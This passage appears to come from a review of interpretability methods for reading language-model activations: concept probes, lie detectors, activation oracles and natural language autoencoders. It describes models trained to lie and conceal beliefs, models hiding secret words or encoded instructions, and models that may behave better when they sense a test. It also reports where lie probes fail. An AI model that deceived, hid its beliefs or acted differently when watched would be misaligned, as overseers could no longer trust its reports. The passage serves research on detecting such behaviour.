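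The six moral categories have separate directions with a common part. The average cosine between their probes' weights was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts with the same kind of pairs. If the models only detected that a text was about morality, the six probes would have nearly the same weights, and the cosine would be close to 1. The common part may not be specifically moral, since Reblitz-Richardson did not rule out that it reflects emotional content.

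The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The probes showed no sign of this grouping, but the test had little chance of detecting it. Six categories divide into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a p-value of 0.10.

These probes have an easier task than the truth probes. Each learned 2,049 parameters from 64 sentences, and they were tested on eight pairs per category from the same generator. An earlier study in the same series distinguished moral from neutral text in the first layer of one of the models, which suggests that individual words are often enough to tell the two apart.

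In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) controlled for such clues more carefully. They probed for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took sentences from old novels and had GPT-4o write two new sentences with the same structure as each, one with the concept and one without, so that a probe could not use sentence structure to predict the label. In Llama 3 8B, probe accuracy was near chance before the first layer and well above chance in every later layer. Probes with fewer than 80 parameters still did well.

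They then applied the probes word by word to 32-sentence stories in which the concept appears only in the two sentences linking the paragraphs. In an example for ambition, the probe's output rose above 0.5 as the text began to imply ambition and fell again afterwards. Probes can thus track a concept that appears in only part of a text. But the same language model wrote and labelled all the material, so the probes may reflect that model's criteria for ambition.

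### Lies from prompts and lies from training

A truth probe classifies a statement as true or false, while a lie detector has to find a conflict between what a model states and what it represents as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Two were linear probes on activations. The third used the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions, and the fourth was another language model that read the tested model's written reasoning.

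For the main dataset, prompts led the models to lie about trivia questions they answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The first three detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. All four detectors did better on more capable models.

The researchers then trained models to lie. This is difficult because a model trained to state that the sky is green may come to represent it as green, or may learn a reflex that involves no belief. In seven existing families of such models, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they stated, so they trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One treats every user as a woman. When it translates "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form, and its reasoning gives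 the user's gender as the cause. But when asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

On these models, the two older detectors scored 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing. A new probe, trained on conversations that continue with a question about whether the model lied, scored 0.65. The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues point out that this result is partly circular, because they had selected the models for revealing their beliefs in their reasoning.

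The drop may have occurred because the probes had learned features of prompts that encourage lying, which are absent when the lying comes from training. The results on prompted lying were also weaker than first reported. An earlier study had reported that one of the probes catches at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in its published code and got 73.2% after correcting it.

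Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some open models reliably mislead with statements that aren't false.

### Decoders that answer in words

Each probe discussed so far detects one property, defined in advance by its training labels. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering any question about an activation in ordinary language, and trained a language model to do it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a broader mix of tasks.

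An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Its prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the activation v from the other model enters at a placeholder as

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation there. The rescaling makes the added part as long as h, so that activations from any layer can serve as input. The training examples, about a million in all, asked for three kinds of answer: facts about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no properties of a text, and the tokens just before or after the point where the activation came from.

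The researchers then applied the oracles to models that conceal information. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a word without using it. The oracle received activations from conversations that did not contain the word and named it correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, a Llama model followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that type. Methods that only prompt the model and read its replies still did better than the oracle on one of the three tests of this kind.

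A linear probe could detect the secret word only if somebody had already listed it as a candidate and collected examples. The oracle requires neither step, and its training included no activations from a model with a secret. Unlike the probe, it can give open-ended answers, but about four in five of them were wrong on this test.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. In this method from Anthropic, one language model turns an activation h into a short text z, and another turns the text back into an activation ĥ(z). Both train to make

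‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

small. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph in place of the dictionary. Nothing in this loss makes the text readable, or even about the input. It stays readable because both models first practise on summaries by another model, and a penalty keeps the writer from drifting too far. After the practice stage the texts account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training for 60–80%.

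These texts helped researchers find out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts mentioned the foreign language well before the model used it, and described a user whose first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language.

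### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it does in real use, and it may not mention its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the texts for Claude Opus 4.6 for unspoken suspicions. They could not check directly what the model suspected, so they tested whether the readings varied as expected. Suspicion appeared more often in the texts for test conversations than in those for real ones, and it appeared less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

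This is good evidence that the readings track something related to being tested. It is weaker evidence about any single conversation, because a decoder that responded to artificial-looking input would produce the same pattern even if the model under study inferred nothing from that input.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. An oracle may favour whichever option comes last, so the paper asks the question in both orders and averages the scores. If the evidence for "evaluation" is e and the bias towards the last option is r, the two scores are e + r and e − r, which average to e. Averaging removes only this bias, so a general tendency to answer "evaluation" would remain.

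### Telling reading from guessing

A decoder that writes fluent sentences can be wrong in ways that a probe can't, because it may rebuild part of the original text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and gives it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The test with secret words largely rules it out, because the secret word isn't in the text. The test with encoded instructions is less conclusive, because the prompt contains the encoded instruction, and an oracle that recovered the encoded text could in principle decode it.

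A decoder can also fill gaps with plausible details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found decoded texts that named a particular king when the input mentioned only his dynasty. According to *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), such details may come from what the decoder tends to write as a language model. The problem is worse if the decoder starts as a copy of the model it studies, because it then tends to fill gaps the same way that model would. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its results don't distinguish these shared tendencies from information read from the activations. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, however, a separate model with 4 billion parameters decoded the activations of larger models better than decoders built from those models.

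Rebuilding the activation from the description is a partial check, because a description with many invented details should give a poor reconstruction. But the score applies to the description as a whole. In the small network of Lampinen and colleagues, parity accounted for about 5% of the variance, so a description could omit such a feature and still score about 95%. The score probably favours strongly represented features, like the loss of a sparse autoencoder.

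Researchers can test a particular claim in the decoder's text by intervening on the model. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the decoder's text for the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The plan in the text was therefore connected in some way to what the model went on to write.

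Claims that recur in the texts for neighbouring tokens are more often true. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate how far to trust an oracle's answer about a secret word. If the possible words are known, having the oracle score each one works best. Otherwise, the agreement among twenty sampled answers is a good guide. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. However, agreement is also perfect when an oracle always guesses the same common word. To check for this, one can repeat the question with an activation from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it did not come from the activation.

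A decoder's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to mention particular concepts even when the activation contains them. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, an oracle and an autoencoder described the same activations, and their descriptions shared only a minority of concepts. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods before relying on them, although the text presents the method to general readers as one that "does speak for itself".

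The table lists the hardest change of conditions that each reading has faced.

| Concept | Method | Main result | Hardest transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple statements | Difference of means and other linear probes | Reads more than the likelihood of the text | Passed in larger models: from number comparisons to Spanish translations, over 95% |
| Truth, with negation | General direction plus one that flips with "not" | 94% on new topics | Partly passed: 75% on "and" and "or" statements, about 95% on clear role-play replies |
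| Relations between entities | Polar probe | Rank correlation about 0.80 for distance, 0.5–0.7 for type | Partly passed: weaker on new names, and much weaker for some relation types with two more entities |
| Moral categories | Six linear probes | Separate directions with a common part | Only new sentence pairs from the same generator |
| Ambition, investigation, democracy, envy | Linear probes | Well above chance in every layer | From short texts to whole stories: the output followed the concept in an example for ambition |
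| Deception | Linear probes and answer probabilities | 0.81–0.85 balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Failed: 0.50–0.65 on lies learned in training |
| Secret word | Activation oracle | 21%, against 4% for earlier methods using internals | Partly passed: works on models with secrets after training only on ordinary ones, but is usually wrong |
| Awareness of being tested | Natural language autoencoder | More frequent in tests than in real use | Passed, without known answers: rarer when tests look more realistic |
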